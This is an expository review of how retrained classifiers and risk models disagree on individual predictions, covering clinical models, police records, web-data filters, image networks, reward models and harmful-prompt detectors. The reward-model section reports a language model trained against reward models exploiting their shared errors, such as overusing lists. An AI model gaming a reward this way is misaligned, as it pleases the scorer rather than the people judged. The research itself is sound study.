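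For a patient with an estimated risk of death of 0.2, models retrained on bootstrap samples of the full data gave estimates from 0.15 to 0.25. Models retrained on bootstrap samples of data from 500 patients gave estimates from about 0 to 0.8, even though 95% of their C-statistics were between 0.77 and 0.82. With a treatment threshold of 0.1, some patients with an estimated risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance that another model would put them below the threshold. Riley's team calls this probability the classification instability index.

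The range of 0 to 0.8 seems to include the most extreme models. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 10,000 bootstrap models and reported 95% intervals. For one patient, the small-sample model estimated a 0.24 risk of death, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58. This interval is narrower than the earlier range, but it still extends from a fairly low risk to a very high one.

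The average difference between the original and bootstrap estimates was 0.0028 with all 40,830 patients and 0.023 with 500, about eight times as large. If the difference were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would be about nine times as large.

Riley and Collins compared types of model using 752 GUSTO-I patients. The average difference between the original and retrained models' predicted risks was 0.019 for a lasso regression and 0.047 for a random forest with the software's default settings. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.1 in the original forest could get anything from 0 to 0.5 in a retrained one. Limiting each tree to a depth of three reduced the forest's average difference to 0.019, the same as the regression's. The patients and predictors were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the forest's settings. This makes model flexibility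 a more plausible explanation for the chemistry results, although those came from neural networks.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) provides more direct evidence on neural networks, from 100 retrainings on GUSTO-I. The networks' estimates for individual patients varied much more than logistic regression's in every condition tested.

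### How many similar patients an estimate is based on

A large training sample may contain few patients like the one whose risk a doctor wants to know. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose a measure of this. Suppose a doctor had no model and simply counted deaths among N patients with the same characteristics. If their risk is p, the observed share of deaths has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size is the N for which this variance equals that of the model's estimate:

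effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the estimate.

If a patient's estimated risk of death is 20% and the estimate varies across training samples with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the effective sample size is 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² = 100. The estimate is about as certain as one from counting deaths among 100 similar patients.

In a subset of 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, 28 were in shock when they reached hospital. A logistic regression on age and shock gave the patients in shock effective sample sizes of 22 to 56, so it would be misleading to tell one of them that the estimate comes from a study of 1,214 people. In linear regression, the harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes in the training data is exactly the number of patients divided by the number of coefficients. Adding coefficients therefore makes the estimates less certain, although it may remove errors that a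 simpler model would make.

*Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to machine learning. They trained five types of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I and validated them on the 17,796 patients from other countries. The C-statistics were all 0.82 or 0.83, but the effective sample sizes were very different. The last column gives the formula's result for a patient with a 10% risk and the median effective sample size.

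| Model | Median effective sample size | Smallest | Standard deviation at 10% risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 0.7 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 15 |

The random forest's estimates were based on the equivalent of about four patients out of 23,034, yet its C-statistic was as good as the neural network's. Thomassen and colleagues used the default settings for the forest but tuned XGBoost, the elastic net and the neural network, so the result may reflect those settings more than random forests in general. The regressions were much more stable for most patients, but logistic regression had an effective sample size of only 12 for one patient.

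These figures come from a modified bootstrap that simulates new outcomes from the fitted model. In Thomassen and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary bootstrap made random forests look more stable than they were and neural networks look less stable. The chemistry experiments used the ordinary bootstrap with neural networks, so their estimates of disagreement may be too high. However, the simulations kept the same patients and redrew only which of them died, so they don't show how well either method imitates a sample of new patients.

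### Differences between modelling choices

A large sample can make one kind of model stable, but another team may build a different kind. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the same English database to test how such choices affect patients' predicted risks. They started with the predictors of QRISK2, an earlier version of QRISK3, and made a series of reasonable changes, such as adding predictors and allowing for differences between regions. Of the women at 9–10% risk in the first model, the middle 95% had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last, although the models' C-statistics were all between 0.86 and 0.87.

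The most important choice was whether to account for the decline in the rate of cardiovascular disease, which was about 4% a year. The 2019 study extrapolated to the national population and estimated that the statin eligibility of 3.8 million people could depend on the model. The range of 11.9 points is far wider than the 1.60 points from retraining on samples of 100,000, even allowing for the different percentiles. At that sample size, modelling choices can matter much more than which patients are in the sample.

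*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ovarian cancer, based on 59,400 models applied to the same 100 patients. Larger training samples considerably reduced the variation due to sampling, but variation due to modelling choices, measurement procedures and differences between populations remained large.

Li and colleagues report the largest disagreement, using data from 3.66 million English patients. They compared 19 techniques with C-statistics of about 0.87, including random forests, neural networks and QRISK3. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that threshold with another model. But part of the difference came from how the models handled censoring, which here means patients leaving their practice before the ten years were over.

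Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, and half move away after five years. If the disease occurs at a steady rate, their medical practice records about 50 cases among those who stay and 25 among those who leave. A model that counts everyone else as healthy estimates a risk of 7.5%. Cox regression avoids this error by counting each patient only for the time under observation, but many common machine-learning programs don't. The problem was severe in Li and colleagues' data. When they excluded patients who were lost to follow-up before ten years without a recorded case, only 0.45 million remained.

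The resulting bias is visible in the individual estimates. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5–10.5%, one neural network predicted risks of 2.4–7.2% and one random forest predicted 2.9–9.2%. For 95% of patients, the difference between a neural network's estimate and QRISK3's ranged from −23.2 to +0.1 percentage points, so the neural network's estimate was almost always lower. Random differences between training samples would instead raise some estimates and lower others.

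Censoring doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. When Li and colleagues excluded the censored patients, the size of the estimates changed but their variability did not. The 57.8% therefore combines a shared bias with disagreement about individual patients, so it is not an estimate of how often retraining the same model would change a treatment decision.

### Benefit to a population despite unstable estimates

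A model can improve the health of a population even if retraining would change many individual decisions. Pate and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct flag (10% divided by 90%). The model trained on all 1.87 million women had a net benefit of 0.022, equivalent to finding 22 future patients per 1,000 women with no false alarms.

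Of the models trained on 10,000 women, 95% had a net benefit between 0.021 and 0.022. Models trained on 1,434 women had a median net benefit of 0.020, about nine tenths of the benefit from the full data, even though more than a quarter of them would place a typical woman with a 14–15% risk below the 10% treatment threshold. Most changes of decision affect women with a risk near 10%. The threshold was chosen so that the expected benefit and harm of treatment are almost equal for these women, so treating one of them instead of another makes little difference to the total net benefit.

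Riley and co-authors argue in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* that offering statins to everyone with an estimated risk above 10% may still reduce cardiovascular disease in the UK, even if another model would put some people on the other side of the threshold. They add that instability matters less far from the threshold. If doctors act at a risk of 5–10%, they would make the same decision whether a patient's risk is 30% or nearly 100%. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, the GUSTO-I estimates for high-risk patients varied considerably between models, though these patients' classification could remain stable. Such variation could still make a doctor less confident in the estimate.

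The argument is weaker when a model is meant to help a particular person. Riley and co-authors give the example of predicting injuries in elite athletes, where the aim is to protect each player. Pate and colleagues also take instability as a sign that a larger sample could improve the model. With a sample of 10,000 women, the possible gain in net benefit was at most about one case per 1,000 women, which is small for a single practice but could be worthwhile across a country.

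Uncertainty can also affect the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted regression gave him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%, which would favour no biopsy. They recommend that developers quantify the uncertainty of individual estimates. Patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know this uncertainty, but Riley and colleagues don't recommend that doctors always mention it, because a second layer of uncertainty can be hard to understand and may make some patients more anxious.

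## Classifiers applied to collections unlike their labelled samples

In most of the retraining experiments, the test items came from the same source as the training sample. Real collections often differ quite a lot from the labelled items, because people choose to label the items a classifier can learn most from. For example, if very few letters in a hospital's archive report a drug reaction, staff will probably search for words such as "rash" and "allergic" and label the letters they find. The labelled sample will then contain enough positives, but few that describe a reaction in other words, and few of the ordinary letters that make up most of the archive.

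Classifiers trained on similar samples can disagree more often on a collection unlike those samples, because training constrains their decisions only for the kinds of items the samples contain. For example, two toxic-comment classifiers might each rely on a different insult. If the two insults nearly always occur together in the labelled comments, the classifiers will agree on nearly all of those comments. If 30% of the comments in a new collection contain exactly one of the insults, the classifiers will disagree on that 30%. A validation set from the original source would contain too few such comments to reveal the problem.

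The disagreement rate can also fall. A keyword search finds many near misses, such as letters about hay fever, whereas any reasonable classifier would reject most of the other letters in the archive. As with enriched validation sets, two classifiers can then agree on almost every letter in the archive and still flag quite different sets of letters.

Results from collections unlike the labelled samples are harder to interpret than results from the retraining experiments, because the items, the definition of a positive and the type of model often all change at once.

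### Police misconduct records

When a California police agency investigates an officer, it must notify the officer in writing. Researchers can use these notices to learn when an investigation started and what the original allegations were, but the notices are scattered through millions of scanned pages. Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, describes a classifier for finding their first pages. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit research organisation and a partner in the project, published the account.

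To choose pages to label, the team checked each page for nine text patterns, such as the word "complaint" or a line beginning "TO:". They sampled most heavily from pages with many matches and limited the number from any one county. A small language model proposed a label for each page, and a person or a larger language model checked it. This produced 1,648 labelled pages, 291 of which (18%) were first pages of notices.

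The classifier is a logistic regression that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, along with five features for phrases such as "you are the subject". For the main test, the team trained it on 1,186 pages and tested it on the other 462, which people had checked. It found 101 of the 109 notices and wrongly flagged 38 other pages, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 73%. The team also scored the whole collection of about 2.8 million pages:

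| Score | Pages in the collection | Result on the human-checked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | About 2.6 million (91.4%) | None was a notice |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | About 241,000 (8.5%) | Scores tended to overstate the chance of a notice |
| Above 0.9 | About 1,600 (under 0.1%) | About 96% were notices |

Nobody ran a second classifier on the collection, so the project does not measure disagreement, but the scores show how much disagreement is possible. For every page that scored above 0.9, about 150 scored between 0.1 and 0.9. If a retrained classifier changed the labels of 5% of these middle pages, about 12,000 labels would change, more than seven times the number of pages that scored above 0.9. The actual number would depend on how many pages scored close to the decision threshold.

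The lowest-scoring pages could still contain many notices. At most 315 of the human-checked pages without a notice scored below 0.1, because the other 38 scored at least 0.5. Even if 315 random pages contained no notices, a rate of up to 0.95% would still be plausible, or about 24,000 missed notices in the 2.6 million pages. The checked pages weren't random, and Andrews warns that the results describe the labelled pages and are not estimates for the whole collection.

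Some evidence suggests that another training sample would have produced a somewhat different rule. A few of the classifier's features were tied to particular agencies and names, so a classifier trained on a sample from other agencies would probably have given weight to other names. The labels could also have differed. The larger language model and the human reviewers agreed on 91.5% of the roughly 460 pages where both gave a clear answer, and the model tended to label borderline pages as notices.

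The choice of model could matter too. Logistic regression and a random forest were compared by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the labelled pages is classified by a model trained on the other four fifths. Both had an average precision of 0.88. (Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds.) But at a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression flagged about 331 of the 1,648 pages and the forest about 217, judging by the published recall and precision. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 114 pages, or 7%. Setting the thresholds so that both flagged the same number would probably remove some of this disagreement.

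An ensemble of these two models scored higher than logistic regression in cross-validation, but the gain disappeared on the human-checked pages. Andrews attributes this to the labels. Most of the cross-validation labels came from the language model, and the ensemble seems to have fitted patterns in that model's labelling. The mix of pages may have contributed, since 24% of the human-checked pages were notices, compared with 15% of the rest. Either way, comparing the classifiers on one set of labelled pages gave a misleading ranking for another set from the same project.

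### Web pages and definitions of quality

Companies that train language models collect text from billions of web pages and use classifiers to select the better ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), describes the usual method. Developers use a small curated set, such as good answers to questions, as positive examples and random web pages as negative ones. They train a classifier to tell the two apart, score every page in the collection and keep the highest-scoring fraction. The positives often come from outside the collection, and nobody has judged whether any particular web page is good. Validation accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier separates the curated set from the web, not how well it finds useful pages.

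An ideal classifier trained to distinguish curated pages from web pages ranks each page by how common its kind is in the curated set divided by how common it is on the web. If this ratio is r and the training sample has equal numbers from both sources, the score is r/(r + 1). Suppose product guides make up 10% of both the curated set and the web, so their ratio is 1 and their score is 0.5. If worked mathematics problems make up 1% of the curated set but only 0.1% of the web, their ratio is 10 and their score is 0.91. The classifier ranks the mathematics problems higher even though product guides are ten times as common in the curated set.

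The selected pages therefore do not necessarily resemble the curated set as a whole. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training small language models on increasingly selective collections. Accuracy on school science questions generally improved, but for several curated sets, models trained on the most selective collections were worse at predicting the curated text itself.

The ratio also suggests which pages' rankings would change most with a new training sample. A kind of page that makes up 0.1% of the web appears about 100 times in a sample of 100,000 web pages, give or take 10, so its estimated ratio varies by about 10% from sample to sample. A kind that makes up 0.001% appears about once on average, and may not appear at all. Unless the classifier can learn about these rare pages from similar ones, their ranking depends heavily on which pages were sampled.

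The best-known figures on disagreement between web filters come from Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a training dataset made by Nvidia. They applied two public classifiers to one snapshot of Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of the web, and compared the pages each rated high quality.

| Pages selected | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
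| Only by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| Only by the DCLM classifier | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

The positive overlap was only 10.1%, though this is still more than chance would produce. In a larger set of snapshots, the classifiers selected 8% and 11% of the text, and two independent selections of these sizes would have an overlap of about 5%. Only 368 websites appeared in both classifiers' lists of the 1,000 most frequently selected sites. Even a shared site could contribute different pages. The blogging site wordpress.com was at the top of both lists, but with about 39,000 pages in one and 85,000 in the other.

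These figures are weak evidence about the effects of retraining, because the two classifiers use different definitions of quality. FineWeb-Edu's training labels are a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM's positive examples are instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. An encyclopaedia entry could reasonably pass one filter and fail the other. FineWeb-Edu's most frequent sites included a dictionary and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, while DCLM's included the blogging site LiveJournal and Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis.

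Su and colleagues trained two language models of the same size, one on each classifier's selection, and added the same books, papers and code to both training sets. Although the selections overlapped little, the models' average scores on nine benchmarks were similar, at 59.0 and 58.4. Their scores on individual benchmarks differed more. On questions about social situations, for example, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 45.8 and the other scored 33.9.

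### A new sample with the same definition

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the sample alone in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (April 2026). They drew different documents from the same sources of positive and negative examples, so the definition of quality stayed the same. They trained the same kind of small neural network on the new sample, used it to select web text, and trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the selection. The table shows the language models' average benchmark accuracy for each language.

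| Language | No filter | Original classifier | Classifier with a redrawn sample | Change from redrawing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 37.11% | 37.08% | 37.34% | +0.26 |
| Chinese | 40.24% | 41.90% | 41.78% | −0.12 |
| French | 39.54% | 40.89% | 40.13% | −0.76 |
| Spanish | 36.35% | 37.53% | 38.36% | +0.83 |

The changes in French and Spanish are large compared with the benefit of filtering. Filtering with the original French classifier improved accuracy by 1.35 points over unfiltered text, and redrawing the classifier's sample removed more than half of that gain. In Spanish, the original gain was 1.18 points, and redrawing added another 0.83. The change in Arabic may be small partly because the filter was looser, keeping 56% of the text instead of the 10% usual for the other languages.

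But each figure comes from a single language model, and training also involves chance. Turki and colleagues checked this in French by retraining the language model on the same selected text, changing only the seed. Accuracy fell by 0.31 points, less than half as much as with the redrawn sample, and they concluded that the instability came mainly from sampling for the classifier.

The French results support that conclusion only weakly, because nearly all of the 0.76-point drop comes from one of the eight benchmarks, a test of what pronouns refer to. Accuracy on it fell from 65.06% to 59.04%, while the average change on the other seven was −0.01 points. The published French scores on this test are all multiples of 1/83, so it probably has 83 questions, and the two models probably differed by five correct answers. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about five points. The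 Spanish change is more convincing because accuracy rose on five of the seven benchmarks, but there was no Spanish run with only the language model's seed changed.

The benchmark scores also don't measure how many web pages the redrawn classifier selected differently. A large change in the selection could leave a language model's accuracy almost the same, as the two filters in *Nemotron-CC* illustrate. A small change could also alter accuracy a lot if it affects pages that happen to help with a particular test.

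A related experiment suggests how different the selections could be. Turki and colleagues trained classifiers on documents in other languages and used them to rank French pages. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the original French classifier, where 1 would mean the same order. If the two scores were related like jointly normal variables, filters keeping the top 10% of each ranking would share only about 67% of their pages, a positive overlap of about 50%. That overlap is still far more than the 10% for the two filters with different definitions, although the collections and methods also differ.

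The language model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection of French text had an accuracy of 41.51%, compared with 40.89% for the one trained on the original French classifier's selection. This suggests that a noticeably different ranking can be about as useful. Given how much the scores vary between runs, the difference isn't good evidence that the Nordic classifier is better.

### The same networks on unfamiliar images

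Researchers can measure how much an unfamiliar collection adds to disagreement by applying the same set of classifiers to familiar and unfamiliar items. D'Amour and colleagues did this in 2020 with fifty image classifiers of the ResNet-50 design, which they trained on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also tested thirty networks of a larger design, BiT, which had been trained on 300 million other images before ImageNet. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

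| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed in contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy, as a proportion, was 0.001 on standard photographs and 0.024 on pixelated ones. Chance differences on individual images can't explain the larger figure. The test has 50,000 images, so if each network's mistakes had been independent from one image to the next, the standard deviation would have been at most about 0.002. Some networks really were better than others at recognising pixelated images. Accuracy on standard photographs correlated only weakly with accuracy on pixelated ones, so it gave little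 indication of which networks these were.

Jordan found that networks tested on ordinary images mislabelled different images but were almost equally accurate overall. On pixelated images, by contrast, the choice of network affects both the individual labels and the total number of mistakes. A larger collection of pixelated images would not make the networks' accuracies more alike.

ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy on it was low and varied little between networks, but on average two ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to half of the images.

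| | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Disagreement divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT on ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT on ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

Part of the increase comes from a different mix of classes. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and these seem to be harder than average. On ImageNet photographs of those classes, the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of images and the BiT networks on 9.4%. The rest of the increase, to 50.9% and 25.3% on ObjectNet, comes from the change in the photographs.

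Disagreement rose almost in proportion to the error rate, much as Kirsch and Gal found with other image collections. This means that the unfamiliar photographs did not produce an unusual amount of disagreement for the number of mistakes. (With many classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so the two-class formula linking error and disagreement doesn't apply here.)

The experiment shows that the same two classifiers can disagree much more on a different collection than on validation data. It can't show how training on a new labelled sample would affect disagreement on ObjectNet, because these networks were all trained on the same sample.

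Results for medical images were more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the starting weights for the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the networks predicted probabilities that matched actual disease rates about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but the quality of the match differed markedly for the new one. This result is fairly strong, although only 287 test images came from the new camera.

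*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports similar variation between skin types for networks that recognise skin conditions. In the full paper, however, the small number of test images was enough to explain the variation for most skin types. One type showed more variation than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03), but the researchers had examined several types and called the results exploratory.

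### Reward models

Some collections change in response to the classifier. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so in effect it classifies which of two answers is better. Developers use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher. Both uses favour answers that the reward model has overrated.

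Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They trained five language models from scratch on general text, then trained each one five times on the task's labelled data. For the largest models that judged summaries of Reddit posts, validation accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

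They then had the reward models score 16 new answers to the same prompt. On two of the tasks, summarising posts and answering as a helpful assistant, reward models from different initial training runs scored different answers highest more than half of the time, whatever their size. Agreeing on the best of 16 is a demanding test because, if several answers are almost equally good, a small difference in the scores is enough to change which comes first. The same was true of the short lists of molecules in Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments.

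But some of the differences were between answers that weren't equally good. Reward models from other initial training runs gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than the model that had chosen them did. An answer is chosen partly because it is good and partly because one model's errors favour it, and another model is unlikely to make all the same errors. Models from the same initial training run gave these answers higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the errors.

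Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to raise its score from a reward model. During training, they regularly sampled five summaries per post and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training went on, and the drop was largest when the language model was free to move far from its original style. The reward model used in training helped cause this distribution shift, whereas the police records would have been the same whichever classifier the team had used.

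The reward models also shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the labelled data for the assistant task were lists. After training against three of the five reward models in one group, about half of the language model's answers were lists, and the same happened when it was trained on the five models' average score. The reward models agreed in scoring lists higher, although the people who labelled the data had shown no such preference. Comparing the reward models' labels would not reveal such a shared error.

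The experiment supports the general pattern that models with similar validation scores can behave differently on new items, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the labelled sample, because all 25 models for a task used the same labelled data. The five initial training runs differed in both their starting weights and the general text they used, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

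More recent evidence points the same way but must be interpreted carefully. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. This doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about which answer is best, because training on pairs normally determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 6 and 7, both prefer the same answer by the same margin.

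### Leaving a whole dataset out

When a labelled collection combines several datasets, researchers can test classifiers on unfamiliar items without labelling any more. They train a classifier on all the datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The classifiers were logistic regressions that used a language model's internal activity as features.

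Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC for one language model was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test data, but 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. The classifier therefore misranked 8.8% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts instead of 0.4%. For four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

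The structure of the data explains some of the difference. Eleven of the 17 datasets (after merging two similar ones) each contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A classifier could therefore do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, for example from its formatting, which would not help on a new dataset. Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on five datasets with a substantial share of both classes when the dataset was absent from training.

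Leaving a dataset out also changes the training sample drastically, so the results give a rough idea of how much classifiers would disagree. On one dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the error rate was 5.5% when training included other prompts from that dataset and 30.9% when it didn't. If both rates applied to the same prompts, the two classifiers would disagree on between 25.4% and 36.4% of them. This range is approximate because Fomin measured the two rates on different selections of prompts.

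The cause of the disagreement is less clear than its size. A dataset from another source can differ in its topics, formatting and proportion of harmful prompts, and its creators may have defined "harmful" differently. A classifier that fails on it may have learned too narrow a rule, or it may be applying a different definition. The result also depends on which datasets the researchers included, and it may be too optimistic if several have similar origins.

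Labels can be compared directly in one result, where classifiers built on two different language models labelled 1,054 harmful prompts that were absent from training. One flagged 98.9% of the prompts and the other flagged none, so they disagreed on 98.9% of the dataset. In cross-validation, their AUCs had been 0.996 and 0.998. Different thresholds might have reduced the disagreement, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But the cross-validation results alone would have given a team no reason to expect that the thresholds needed changing.

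## How to measure reliability when the training sample matters

In measurement theory, a test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its designer intended. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies both terms to algorithms such as those that predict reoffending. Its definition of reliability includes repetition with "alternative instruments that measure the same thing", which fits two classifiers trained on different samples for the same task. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. An algorithm trained on arrest records might give each defendant the same prediction after every retraining and still be a poor measure of reoffending, because police arrest some groups more often than others for the same crimes.

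Some researchers use "reliability" to mean the correctness of a single prediction. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) ask whether a patient can rely on a model's prediction in their own case, however well the model does on average. Comparing retrained classifiers can measure how repeatable a prediction is, but not whether it is correct.

### Three different questions

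A hospital that asks how reliable its classifier is could mean any of these questions:

| Question | What to measure | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | The share of the population it labels correctly | True labels for a random sample of the population |
| How accurate is the training procedure on average? | The average of that share over training samples of the same size | Several training samples and labelled test items |
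| How far does one letter's label depend on the sample? | The probability that another training sample would change it | Several training samples, but no label for the letter |

The average estimated risk can vary little between models trained on different samples even when the estimates for one person vary widely. Riley and Collins simulated a disease with a true average risk of 0.5 and trained 1,000 models on samples of 5,000 people each. The models' average estimated risk almost always fell between 0.49 and 0.51, but the estimates for one person with a true risk of 0.5 varied by about 0.1 in either direction. With samples of 100 people, estimates for such a person ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

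Cross-validation is a poor measure of one particular classifier's accuracy. It trains several classifiers on parts of the data and averages their scores, so it mainly estimates the accuracy of the training procedure. Yousef cites studies in which these estimates correlated only weakly, across training samples, with the true accuracy of the classifier trained on each sample. A high cross-validation score therefore gives a team little reason to think that its own sample produced an unusually accurate classifier.

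### Is the training sample part of the method?

Statisticians call a factor a random effect if its values in a study are a sample of those it could have taken. Yousef argues for treating the training sample as a random effect when assessing a medical test based on many biological measurements. The technology being assessed is the combination of measurements and type of classifier. The patients in the training sample are there by chance, so a result that depends on which patients were included doesn't describe the technology.

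Dave and colleagues used 95 biopsies from patients with follicular lymphoma to train a model to predict survival. When they tested it on 96 others, its predictions were significantly associated with survival (p < 0.001). The statistician Robert Tibshirani then swapped the two halves and repeated the procedure, but it no longer produced the model. Dave and colleagues had kept training and test data separate, as good practice requires, but they couldn't tell from a single split how much the result depended on the training half.

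Developers sometimes reply that their classifier is frozen, so the hospital will apply one fixed rule and no patient will encounter the rules that other samples would have produced. Yousef answers that developers keep collecting data and updating their algorithms, so the classifier will change.

That answer is convincing for a product with regular updates but less so for a classifier that a team runs once over an archive. To estimate that classifier's accuracy, the team only needs a random labelled sample of the archive. But even with the classifier frozen, a letter's label depends just as much on which 800 letters the staff happened to read. That dependence matters if the hospital has to justify a decision about one patient, or if other researchers want to repeat the work with their own sample.

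There is also a statistical reason why many people ignore the training sample. Yousef describes a textbook analysis by Fukunaga of classifiers that are close to the best possible. For these, the variance in performance due to the training sample is inversely proportional to the square of its size, while the variance due to the test sample is inversely proportional to its size, so most of the variance comes from the test sample. The cut-off illustration behaves the same way, because a small error in the cut-off barely reduces accuracy. Yousef objects that classifiers built from thousands of measurements on a few hundred patients are rarely close to the best possible. Even where Fukunaga's result holds, it applies to error rates and not to individual labels.

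### Measures for two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers both flag n₂ items, exactly one of them flags n₁ items, and neither flags n₀, out of N in total. Then

disagreement rate = n₁ / N

positive overlap = n₂ / (n₂ + n₁).

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, if each classifier flagged items at random at its own rate. If A flags a share p_A of the items and B flags p_B, then

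chance agreement = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for identical labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the constructed example with a million items, each classifier flags 1.89% of the population, so chance agreement is 96.29%. Observed agreement is 98.71%, and kappa is (0.9871 − 0.9629)/(1 − 0.9629), or 0.65. On the balanced validation set, each classifier flags 45.5% of the items, so chance agreement is 50.4%, and kappa is 0.89.

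| | Balanced validation set | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Positive overlap | 88% | 49% |

Kappa and positive overlap are both lower on the population than on the validation set, even though the disagreement rate is lower too. Unlike the disagreement rate, kappa allows for the many items that neither classifier would flag. But its value depends on both the classifiers and the mix of items, so comparing kappas from datasets with different prevalence can be misleading. Kappa also depends on what the calculation compares. Klein and colleagues calculated it from whether each classifier was right, which makes chance agreement depend on error rates. Their method gives a kappa of 0.46 on the validation set and 0.40 on the population for the same two classifiers.

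Positive overlap leaves out items that neither classifier flags, so it doesn't measure shared misses. It also penalises lists of different lengths. If A flags 100 items and B flags the same 100 plus another 100, overlap is 50%.

### Measures for many classifiers

To calculate a person's classification instability index, as Riley and Collins define it, a team trains B models on bootstrap samples and compares their classifications with the original model's:

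instability index = number of bootstrap models that differ from the original / B.

If the hospital's classifier flags a letter and 60 of 200 bootstrap classifiers don't, the index is 0.30. If 180 of the 200 disagreed with the original, the index would be 0.90, but two bootstrap classifiers picked at random would disagree with each other only about 18% of the time. The index is useful for a frozen classifier because it identifies labels that few other samples would have produced.

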